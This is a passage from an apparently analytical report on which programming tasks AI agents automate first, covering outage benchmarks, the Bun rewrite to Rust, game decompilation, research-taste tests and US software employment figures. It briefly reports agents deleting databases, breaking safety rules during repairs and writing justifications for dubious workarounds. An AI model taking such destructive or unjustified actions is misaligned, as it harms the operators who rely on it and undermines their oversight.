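Staged release, such as the canary at Imprint, limits how many customers a bad change reaches. It works for program code, but not for a database that all the servers share.

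Rollback means returning to the previous version. With infrastructure as code, an engineer can restore the old file and run the tool again, but this recreates the database without its data. Recovering the data requires backups, and PocketOS's experience suggests keeping them where the agent has no access. In the example above, a good backup that cuts recovery from 2,000 hours to 20 also cuts the average recovery time per task from 2 hours to 0.02 hours, or just over a minute.

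Asking a person to approve each command is less reliable. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests. A company also can't rely on the agent to be more careful when more is at stake. In their tests, agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64 per cent when it described a shared or live one. Naming the exact target made far more difference. When agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more 68 per cent of the time if the target was precisely named, but only 9 per cent of the time with the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one".

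A software factory typically has separate environments, narrow permissions and standard releases. In a small craft shop, one developer may hold every password and release changes from a laptop. The developer knows which database is which, but an agent using the same passwords does not. The shop may therefore have to organise its infrastructure more like a factory's before it can safely automate infrastructure tasks, even if it keeps designing and writing software as before.

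### How well do agents handle outages?

Outages are the main subject of site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping live services running. When *ITBench* came out in 2025, agents resolved only 11.4 per cent of its SRE scenarios. Later tests are harder to compare because each measures something different:

- Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses recorded data from 59 incidents. The agent has to name the causes but doesn't repair anything.
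- Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, broke running test systems in 90 ways and had agents diagnose and repair them.
- Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, set 12 deployment and repair tasks, and also checked whether repairs survived a restart and whether agents tidied up.
- Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, kept introducing new faults while the agent was still dealing with earlier ones.
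- Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, ran 20 incidents in realistic business applications. A repair passed only if the service stayed healthy under traffic and the agent had changed nothing it shouldn't.

| Test | Best result | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 47% in May 2026 | Listing symptoms as causes |
| Clark and colleagues | 72.6% of diagnoses and 78.5% of repairs | Faults outside the application, such as in hardware |
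| Gao and colleagues | 77.8% of attempts perfect | Cleaning up afterwards |
| Tian and colleagues | 41.3 points out of 100 | Repairing faults in time |
| Fu and colleagues | 64.3% of attempts | Knowing when the repair is finished |

Scores have risen quickly on tests that have stayed the same. By late November, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* had risen from 47 to 56.2 per cent. An agent on this benchmark scores zero if it misses any cause, and loses marks for each wrong cause it adds.

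Tian and colleagues provide the best evidence for ranking alert-sorting ahead of handling outages, because they scored both in the same runs. The best agent correctly connected alerts to 77.5 per cent of the faults and located 49.1 per cent, but repaired only 1.7 per cent while they were active. A rule-based program without AI came second overall and connected alerts to 65.8 per cent of the faults, so alert-sorting was already partly automated.

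The repair figure understates what agents can do. About 60 faults arrived within an hour, each lasted between four and twelve minutes, and the agent could act only once every two minutes. The researchers also used inexpensive models. Agents scored much higher on repair in the other tests, where they had one problem at a time and longer to solve it.

Agents can still fail after finding the right repair. In the 3,000 runs by Fu and colleagues, agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. They carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but 672 of these runs still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped too early, for instance while a backlog of messages or duplicate records remained. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, sometimes by changing a setting again after it was already correct.

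Raising the thinking effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the success rate only from 39.2 to 43.8 per cent, while the cost per run more than doubled. Even so, the strongest model averaged $3.28 per incident, far less than the cost of an hour of an engineer's time, so *a* is already tiny in the rule for handing over a task. The company still needs a higher *p* and a way to check the repair without having an engineer investigate the whole incident again.

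Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern. Agents passed 91.5 per cent of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9 per cent of those on whether the repair would last and 38.9 per cent of those on cleaning up. All the clean-up checks came from two tasks, so the last figure may not be typical. In one task, based on an incident at a university computing centre, agents often restored access to the data but left the incident marked as open, so an engineer who found it would still have to work out whether anything was wrong.

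Most of these tests had no human participants. Fu and colleagues cite one exception, a test on live PostgreSQL databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of the faults and the best automated system 17.9 per cent. That gap may well have narrowed for newer models, but it shows that a system scoring 60 or 70 per cent can still fail at many tasks that people can do.

Diagnosis may not need a general agent. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that collects evidence from the system and gives it to Jev, a tool that picks an answer from a list of options. Of 105 diagnoses, 80 passed, and the median time was 14.6 seconds. Someone has to supply the possible answers, so this approach should work best for faults that resemble earlier ones.

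### What companies report

Few companies that use agents to handle outages have published figures. The Chinese company Infinigence, which runs computing infrastructure for AI, has used agents for this since 2025. According to 智东西's *让AI自己修服务器？* (2026), its average time to deal with a support ticket fell by half, it handled critical faults about six times as efficiently, and output per operations worker rose more than fivefold. Total operating costs fell by only about 30 per cent. With the same amount of work, a fivefold rise in output per worker would have cut labour costs by around 80 per cent, so either the work grew or labour was a modest part of the total. The article doesn't include the methods behind these figures, and Infinigence had an interest in good results.

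Practitioners tend to trust agents more with investigation than with repair. CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, advises companies in *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026) that an ordinary coding agent can already investigate problems in Kubernetes. Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes using Claude for incidents there in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026). He finds it superhuman at reading logs, but it still confuses causes with events that happened at the same time. If errors rise just after a release, for example, an engineer has to consider whether the release or a surge of customers caused them.

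Agents that let companies change code more often may also cause more outages. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which faulty code and configuration accounted for 39.5 per cent of serious incidents. If a company makes three times as many changes, each as risky as before, and other incidents stay constant, serious incidents rise by 79 per cent (3 × 39.5 + 60.5 = 179). Better automatic checks could prevent this, but until they do, agents that write code will add to the work of the people who keep it running.

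### Does "low creativity" describe this work?

"Low creativity" is a fair description of updating a package or adding two servers, which are near the top of the ranking, but a poor description of planning an architecture. Gao and colleagues intend to test whether agents can redesign a system after an incident, but their published results cover only deployment and repair.

The repair in an outage may be a few standard commands, which agents often find within minutes. It is harder to decide which warning to believe, what to leave alone and when the problem is really over. Larson thinks this kind of judgement is now the main constraint on building important software, and that creativity will become the limit only later. He also expects experts to package their judgement in a form that agents can use, so the need for it may not protect engineers' work for long.

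Deleting a database takes no creativity, but the accidents in April and July are a good reason not to leave it to an agent with unrestricted access. A sensible company might let an agent draft designs for a new network long before it lets one delete old backups.

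## Do craft and creativity protect programming work?

One way to predict which programming tasks machines will take over first is to ask how routine each task is, which suggests that skilled and creative work should be safe for longest. A rival way is to ask how easily someone can check the result. By that measure, a difficult task may be automated early if a computer can tell whether the answer is right.

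| | Cheap to check | Expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Running a test checklist | Deleting old backups |
| Skilled | Translating a well-tested program into another language | Choosing which problem to work on |

Both predictors put the checklist first and the choice of problem last, so these tasks can't show which predictor is better. The predictors differ on backups and translation. Companies have good reason to keep agents away from old backups, however dull the task is, which is evidence against routineness as a predictor. Several recent cases show what happened to skilled work that a computer could check.

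### Sumner's rewrite of Bun

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a programming language in which programmers have to release each piece of memory themselves, exactly once. If they forget, the program gradually uses up the computer's memory, and if they do it twice, it may crash. Bun had many bugs of both kinds. Rust, another language, releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

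In May 2026, Sumner moved all 535,496 lines of Bun to Rust in 11 days, supervising up to 64 sessions of Anthropic's Claude at once. The work cost about $165,000 at normal prices (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year, though nobody has done the rewrite by hand for comparison.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how common patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Agents also traced every stored field to work out how long the program needed it. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Sumner tried this process on three of the 1,448 files before running it on the rest. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the full translation took about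 two days, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours.

Bun's existing tests, which contain over a million individual checks, then showed what was still broken. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. The tests were written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions.

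Fujitsu's conversion factory had the same advantage in 1977, since the old program supplied the correct results. But Fujitsu chose conversion because it was repetitive, and Sumner's rewrite, which he calls a "mechanical port", also partly fits the view that routine work is automated first. Much of the work was translating similar patterns over and over. Working out when to release memory was not routine, because the Zig code often left this unstated and experienced programmers had kept getting it wrong.

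The tests missed some bugs. Sumner counts 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke), or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. One came from a safety check that Zig runs in every version of a program but Rust leaves out of the version that customers get. The Zig code did some necessary work inside the check, so the customers' version skipped that work, while the developers' version ran correctly. Another came from a temporary number that an agent left in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed.

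Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works there, so he had an interest in a good result. But people outside Anthropic use Bun too, and the database company Prisma had already launched a test service on the Rust version when he published his account.

Bun's history fits the claim that routine testing is automated first, but it gives programmers little reassurance. The team automated its routine tests long before agents did a year's worth of skilled programming, and those tests made the agents' work possible.

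### Rebuilding games from finished programs

Before a studio releases a game, a compiler usually turns the source code into machine instructions and discards most of the names and comments. Decompiling a game means working backwards from those instructions to source code. In matching decompilation, hobbyists rewrite each piece of code until the original compiler produces exactly the same instructions as in the released game.

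The administrator of decomp.dev, a website for video game decompilation projects, who uses the name Encounter, called the work "brutally difficult" and said that a moderately sized game used to take several people years (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). But a computer can compare two sets of instructions almost instantly. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the recent surge in decompiling to that speed as well as to better AI.

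In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes having agents rebuild the source code of a popular shooting game over three months. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009) and reports that 83 per cent of the game's functions (the separate pieces of the program) now match the original byte for byte.

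This is a better test than Bun, because the agents had no readable original to translate. High wages can't explain why this work was automated early, as they may for hand-loom weaving, because the hobbyists were mostly doing the work for fun.

Encounter announced in October 2026 that decomp.dev was closing, accepting that AI could speed up the work "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews" but saying that it had broken the community. It had become impossible to track who was leading which projects. Some outsiders copied unfinished projects, had AI complete them and contributed almost nothing to the originals. Others rushed out barely working versions of games that people were still decompiling. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also reports complaints about "bad actors" who abused the published code. The site has since disabled its public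 index but will keep records of existing projects, according to Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026). McClure's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (2026) reports that some other communities have given up altogether.

The site used to show how much of each game people had matched, and watching the figure rise kept them motivated. Encounter said that AI users had turned this into "a hollow numbers game". The figure also doesn't measure every part of the craft. According to an account on Willison's weblog, a good match should be simple code that a programmer of the period might have written. Code can produce the right bytes and still be almost unreadable, which no automatic comparison will detect.

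### Two tests of research judgement

Two recent tests measured how well AI models make decisions in AI research, where people often call good judgement about what to try "taste". Their results seem to contradict each other.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight research problems, such as training a language model or choosing its training data. The model being tested chose the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, identical for every model, carried them out. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

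The efficiency multiplier is the time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, while one by an expert cost $9,123, including salary.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The estimated agreement rate for other researchers was 77 per cent.

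| | TasteVal | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| What the model decides | Which experiment to run next on a given problem | Which of two proposals is better |
| Feedback along the way | A score after each experiment | None |
| What determines the mark | Results on data the model has not seen | Agreement with experienced researchers |
| Best model | 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts | 60% |
| People | 1, by definition | An estimated 77% |

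One explanation is that the tests measure different skills. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* distinguishes strategic taste, which it compares to choosing a mountain, from tactical taste, which it compares to choosing how to climb it. TASTE mostly tests strategic taste. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had already made the strategic choice.

Feedback probably matters as much. A model in TasteVal can try a poor idea, see a low score and try something else, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick, reliable scores. When they hid the scores and how they were calculated from the model on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057.

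This is the most direct comparison of the two predictors, because it removes only the check and keeps the research problem the same. But with only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also understates the models' performance relative to people, because the experts could see their scores.

In almost all of these runs, the models made their own test data to replace the missing scores. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it predicted the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 usually set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data were often a poor guide to the hidden score. The effort of checking can therefore vary for the same task. If models get better at building checks, that effort, *c* in the rule for handing over a task, will fall, and work that is now hard to check will become easier to automate.

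*TASTE*'s figure for human agreement should be read with care, because the researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement was only 53 per cent before the discussion. It rose to 68 per cent for revised judgements the researchers were highly confident in, and to 77 per cent once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear gap in scores. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the models had no chance to talk things over. The response was that this was true, but that varying how much the models reason was a more principled way to give them extra thinking.

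Agreement with the experts also doesn't show that a model chose correctly, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. A model that chose better than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs of proposals written in response to different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on the other pairs, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. The result shows that models do not yet reproduce experts' judgement, but some of the gap seems to come from a tendency that developers could correct.

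### Was the winning research creative?

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the AI's final submissions by originality. Many tuned a known method, many others combined existing methods, and some changed part of an existing method. None contained a component that was new to the literature. They checked about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs and found no inventions in those either.

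The human experts did not invent anything either, so this is not clear evidence that creativity is still safe. Of their submissions, 20 per cent tuned a known method, 72 per cent combined methods and 8 per cent changed part of one. The work was skilled, and the experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but doing it well did not require much originality. Many programming jobs are probably like this. A programmer capable of original design may be paid to combine existing parts most weeks.

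The best experts did have an advantage in how carefully they measured, which a craftsman would recognise. They first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to treat a chance improvement as a real one.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified results and what it can do on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that agents wrote. They plan to repeat the trials as models improve.

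A single set of trials can show a gap but not whether it is growing. The version of TasteVal with hidden scores gives a hint, because it covers an older and a newer model. Hiding the scores reduced Opus 4.5's multiplier by about 60 per cent and Opus 5.0's by about half, so the gap did not grow in relative terms. In absolute terms it grew from 0.08 to 0.58, because the newer model was so much better when it could see the scores. A company choosing what to automate next would notice the absolute gap. But Opus 5.0 without scores was still about four times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with them, so models are also improving quickly at work that is hard to check.

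### Naur's theory of programming

Peter Naur, who in 1968 had denied any essential difference between design and production, later made perhaps the best argument for the craft model. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he proposed that programmers mainly produce an understanding of the program, which he called its theory. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the world, why each part is the way it is and how to change the program sensibly. Naur thought code and documents could never fully capture this understanding.

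Naur described a group that had written a compiler and gave it to a second group, which wanted to extend it. The second group had the code, full documentation and the first group's advice, but it often proposed awkward additions where the existing design already offered a simple solution. The first group spotted this immediately. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without the first group's help, the original design was still visible, but additions had made it ineffective. Naur concluded that a program dies when the people who have its theory disperse, even if it continues to run.

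Nobody can tell whether a team has this kind of understanding until the team has to change something difficult. A company could therefore lose it without noticing, because all the tests would still pass.

Sumner seems to have taken the problem seriously. He kept Bun's structure so that anyone who understood the Zig code would recognise the Rust version, and he put off making it look more like ordinary Rust. He had also written the original, which may explain much of the rewrite's success.

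The OpenAI team that wrote no code by hand started with an empty project. Lopopolo reports that after five months the project had about a million lines, from roughly 1,500 pull requests, with three engineers directing the agents. Each engineer submitted about 3.5 pull requests a day, averaging around 670 lines each, for a total of over 2,300 lines a day. Someone who could carefully read 300 lines an hour would need nearly eight hours to read that much. The engineers therefore probably could not have had a theory of the program in Naur's sense, at least at the level of individual functions.

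Agents may not need a theory of the program in Naur's sense. His second group were people with limited time and patience, but an agent can reread a whole program whenever someone wants a change. Written instructions can also record why people made earlier decisions, although Naur would have expected such a record to leave out something important. His evidence was a few cases he had observed. The question needs testing on programs that agents have maintained for years, and few of those exist yet.

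### Oversight and repairing the process

A craftsman who uses agents can still supervise actively by watching the work as it develops and stepping in before mistakes spread. This differs from approving finished pull requests, which had become close to a formality in the factory that Jiang and Lysenko studied.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching. About two minutes into the first full run, agents began interfering with one another's files, so he had Claude change the instructions to forbid the commands that caused this. Later he noticed agents writing suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and the workarounds stopped within a few hours.

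Sumner did not repair the code himself in either case. He describes his approach as "fixing the process that generates the code instead of hand-fixing the code". Factory engineers give the same reply to the craft model. Suppose 5 per cent of Bun's 1,448 files, or about 72, had contained the same mistake. At 20 minutes each, a programmer would have needed 24 hours to repair them, and agents might have repeated the mistake in the next batch. Changing the instructions would clearly be better if it took an hour. Fujitsu's QA department followed the same principle when it began to study what caused defects.

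But somebody has to recognise that a workaround is bad before writing a rule against it. Sumner could do this because he had spent years on the code. The factory engineer's reply therefore explains why a company needs fewer craftsmen per line of code, but doesn't show that it needs none. The reply also applies best to mistakes that recur. If a mistake happens only once, changing the process may take longer than correcting the code, and a small craft shop has more such mistakes.

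### What happens to training?

The craft model depends on apprentices, who learn by doing simple work under supervision. Fixing a small bug teaches a beginner where things are in a program, and a failed test shows what the beginner misunderstood. These tasks are good for learning partly because the feedback is quick and clear, which also makes them easy to give to an agent. If the tasks that are easiest to check are automated first, beginners will lose many of their best exercises early, including some that are not routine.

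Junior programmers' work also covers less of the cost of training them when an agent can do the same work for less. Suppose a junior costs $100,000 a year, takes up $20,000 worth of a senior colleague's time and produces work worth $110,000. Training the junior costs the company a net $10,000. If an agent can do the same work for $10,000, employing the junior saves the company only $10,000, and the net cost of training rises to $110,000.

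A company gets this money back only if the junior stays and becomes good at work that agents can't do. Since a competitor could hire the junior away without paying for any training, each company has a reason to leave training to the others. If most companies do this, nobody will notice a shortage of experienced programmers for years, because the current ones will still be working. Employment figures for young developers can show whether companies have cut back on beginners, but not how many masters the industry will need in 2040.

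The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The first operators of automatic plants had once run similar plants by hand and knew what to do when the controls failed. Their successors would have the same responsibility without that practice. Sumner is like those first operators because he wrote Bun before coding agents existed. Someone who starts work in 2027 may be asked to supervise 64 agents without ever having tracked down a memory error alone.

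Programmers stopped practising machine code after compilers arrived, and the profession flourished. At Fujitsu, better tools let junior programmers start designing whole systems sooner. Agents might likewise spare beginners some drudgery and let them learn about customers and design earlier. But Fortran programmers still had to work out every step of the program and find their own mistakes, so they kept practising the part of the job that remained. A beginner who asks an agent for a finished feature may not practise either skill.

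Companies could set aside some real tasks for beginners, though the work would take longer. They could also build exercises in which trainees practise on digital twins like StrongDM's, or learn to handle outages on the deliberately broken systems that Clark and colleagues built to test agents. No customers would be waiting, but an employer would have to be willing to pay for the trainees' hours.

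## Who in software has lost work so far?

Young people looking for a first job seem to have lost the most, mainly because companies are hiring fewer of them. The United States, which has the most detailed figures, still employs more software developers than it did when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It is harder to tell how testers and administrators have fared, because official counts change from year to year for reasons that may be unrelated to automation.

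### Four occupations

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts developers, testers, programmers and administrators separately, and each year it projects how many jobs each occupation will have in ten years. The table shows the projections that start from 2024. The figures for developers and testers come from O*NET OnLine, which republishes the Bureau's data (for testers, in *National Employment Trends*). The figures for programmers and administrators come from the Bureau's *Computer Programmers* and *Network and Computer Systems Administrators*.

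| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Projected change by 2034 | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,693,800 | +267,700 | +16% |
| QA analysts and testers | 201,700 | +20,200 | +10% |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 331,500 | −13,800 | −4% |
| Computer programmers | 121,200 | −7,200 | −6% |

Programmers rank last, administrators are close to the bottom, and the Bureau expected the number of testers to grow. If testing and infrastructure jobs were the first to go, testers and administrators should rank lowest.

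In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published new projections that start from 2025. Its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* counts 1,717,800 developers and 187,600 testers, and projects growth of 10 per cent for developers and 6 per cent for testers. Both projections are lower than in the previous round, and the drop in percentage points is slightly larger for developers.

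The starting figures for testers fell from 201,700 to 187,600 in a year, but the difference of 14,100, or 7 per cent, may not measure jobs lost, because the figures come from separate rounds and don't form a clean time series. The figures for programmers show how misleading such a comparison could be. O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends*, which also includes national figures, gives 139,400 programmers for the round that began in 2023 and a projected decline of 10 per cent over ten years. The next round started from 121,200, which is already 13 per cent lower. Either programming jobs disappeared far faster than the Bureau expected, or much of the drop came from revised estimates and from employers using other job titles. Revised estimates and different job titles could also explain some of the apparent loss of testers.

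The projected growth for testers also depends heavily on the starting figure. Growth of 6 per cent would bring their number to 198,200 in 2035, which is lower than the earlier round's count for 2024.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics presents its projections as scenarios rather than forecasts. They assume that technology will improve at roughly its historical pace, and the Bureau warns in *Employment Projections* (2026) that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster. That is a serious limitation for software, given how quickly coding agents have improved. The Bureau adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence of a change, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

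The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also begun to sort occupations by their exposure to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* cautions that high exposure does not imply job losses. Three of the five sources behind the categories cover only what AI could do by mid-2023. All five treat an occupation's tasks as independent of one another, the assumption that Gans and Goldfarb criticised.

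### What happened to computer programmers?

The decline of the computer programmer began long before generative AI. FRED's *Employed full time*, a table of survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000 and 485,000 in 2007, a fall of 30 per cent. (These numbers come from a different survey, so they can't be compared directly with the 121,200 above.)

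The official classification still resembles the division that Goldstine and von Neumann proposed in the 1940s. The Bureau describes developers as people who design programs and work closely with the programmers who write the code, though it adds that some developers write code themselves. Leland Crane and Paul Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, doubt that many developers leave the coding to others. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) mostly relies on O*NET's ratings of how important programming is in each occupation. O*NET has no such rating for developers, so Crane and Soto estimated one from its descriptions of developers' tasks. The estimate was surprisingly low because those tasks are mostly designing software and meeting clients. They overrode it because people who call themselves software developers generally do write code.

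If a company starts calling its programmers developers, their jobs are counted in a growing occupation instead of a shrinking one, even though the work is the same. The figures for programmers are therefore poor evidence that coding was automated before testing. But companies may have dropped the title precisely where coding alone no longer filled a job, so the figures are equally poor evidence against it.

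### More developers, but slower growth

Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, counts 2.5 million American developers in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. His count is much higher than the Bureau's 1.7 million, so only the trend is worth comparing. Bessen explains the increase in the same way as the growth of factory weaving. Software output per developer grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, but total output grew faster, at about 9.3 per cent a year.

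If output grows by 9.3 per cent a year and productivity by 6 per cent, companies need about 3 per cent more developers each year (1.093 ÷ 1.06 = 1.031). If productivity grew by more than about 9.3 per cent a year and output growth did not speed up in response, the number of developers would fall. Bessen thinks a productivity gain of around 50 per cent from AI is unlikely to cause job losses, because productivity rose by 150 per cent between 2003 and 2025 while employment kept growing. But that rise took 22 years, and companies may not find uses for so much extra software if a similar rise happens in three or four.

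Crane and Soto studied a broader group of "coders", which includes developers, programmers, database and systems administrators, and some scientists. The number of coders grew by about 4.9 per cent a year before ChatGPT, but growth fell to about 1 per cent a year afterwards.

Some of that slowdown might have happened because the industries that employ coders were struggling. To account for this, Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would have been if their share of jobs within each industry had stayed the same. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 people, 100 of them coders, and shrinks by 10 per cent. If it now has 90 coders, they have shared in its decline, but if it has only 80, something must have affected coders in particular. With this adjustment, coder employment still grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before. After three years, that leaves roughly 9 per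 cent fewer coders than the earlier trend would have produced.

The two studies are compatible. The number of developers can grow strongly while the broader group hardly grows, if other coding occupations shrink or their workers become developers. Neither study found that the number of people who write software has fallen, but Crane and Soto's results suggest that many jobs were never created.

### Job advertisements

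Job advertisements reflect changes in hiring sooner than employment figures do. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, American job postings for software developers rose by almost 15 per cent between late February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, and June 2026. Postings for all jobs fell by 7 per cent over the same period.

In June 2026, developer postings were still 27.5 per cent below their February 2020 level, while postings overall had returned to about where they were. If the 2020 level is 100, developer postings had risen from roughly 63 in February 2025 to 72.5, making up only about a quarter of the lost ground.

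Senior roles accounted for 71 per cent of the increase in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 per cent (many jobs belong to both groups). How much the increase favoured senior developers depends on their earlier share of postings. If two-thirds of postings were already for senior roles, 71 per cent would be close to proportional, but if only a third were, the increase heavily favoured senior developers over beginners.

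Occupations more exposed to AI lost more job postings between 2022 and 2026, but since May 2025 their postings have recovered more strongly than those of other occupations. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that AI may have begun to create jobs in these occupations. Another possible explanation is that the occupations whose postings fell furthest had the most room to recover.

Figures from Dice, another jobs website, seem to contradict the recovery. CIO Dive reports that Dice's count of software development postings was 22 per cent lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while its count of postings with AI in the title was up 173 per cent. The way the two companies classify jobs may partly explain the difference. Indeed includes AI titles in its total for software development, but Dice appears to report them separately. An employer that switched from advertising for a "software developer"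 to advertising for an "AI engineer" would therefore reduce Dice's count of development jobs but not Indeed's.

Indeed's figures also combine QA and infrastructure jobs with other software jobs, so they can't be used to test the claim about them. If a company replaced three testers with three developers, its number of software jobs would stay the same, and the postings would not show that testers had lost work.

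### Workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence on beginners comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies. They followed a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

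Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 workers at the start). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

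These figures cover every exposed occupation, including customer service, so 19 per cent is not an estimate for programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list software development among the occupations where employment of young people has fallen. But the overall gap stays about the same when they leave out computer jobs, so it is not mainly due to programmers.

Reduced hiring explains the gap better than dismissals do. Companies hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations, while those already employed became less likely to leave. A fairly small cut in hiring can have a large effect. Suppose a firm has 100 young workers, and each year 30 per cent of them leave or turn 26. Hiring 30 a year keeps the number steady. If the firm hires only 25 a year, it will have 89 after three years without dismissing anyone. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Californian study with suggestive evidence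 that layoffs are more common among exposed graduates.

The effect of AI on young people's employment seems to depend on how people in an occupation use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI from those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Young people's employment fell in the first group, with no similar decline in the second. The economists suspect that AI is taking over the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that once gave companies a reason to employ beginners. This would fit the pattern in Sumner's rewrite and in game decompilation, where agents did well because a computer could check the result. However, the payroll data don't directly measure how easy work is to check.

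Base pay barely changed, although the records exclude bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a programmer's income. For a time, young developers' pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' pay. Companies may have cut back mainly on the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the average pay of those who remained.

### How solid is the gap?

The strongest evidence against an AI explanation comes from adjusting for education. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the education of people who are now in their early twenties. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations is 18 percentage points, but adjusting for the share of workers with a degree reduces it to 9, which is only marginally significant. In a second sample of firms, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to a statistically insignificant 6.

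This adjustment may remove some of AI's effect. If AI is especially good at what people learn at university, occupations that rely on that learning are more exposed for that reason. But most programmers are graduates, and in occupations where more than 70 per cent of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, with only small differences between more and less exposed jobs. Young programmers may therefore be struggling for the same reasons as other recent graduates, whether or not AI is one of them.

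The ADP results are more trustworthy for software than for the whole economy, judging by how closely they match the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment growth differed by 13.2 points between the most and least exposed occupations in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 in the survey. The smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources disagree mainly about education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where much of the country's software is written, the gap is 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey.

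Crane and Soto cite work by Humlum and Vestergaard that found little effect of generative AI on pay or employment. But the Stanford research institute SIEPR reports that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so other causes may have contributed to the declines.

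### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

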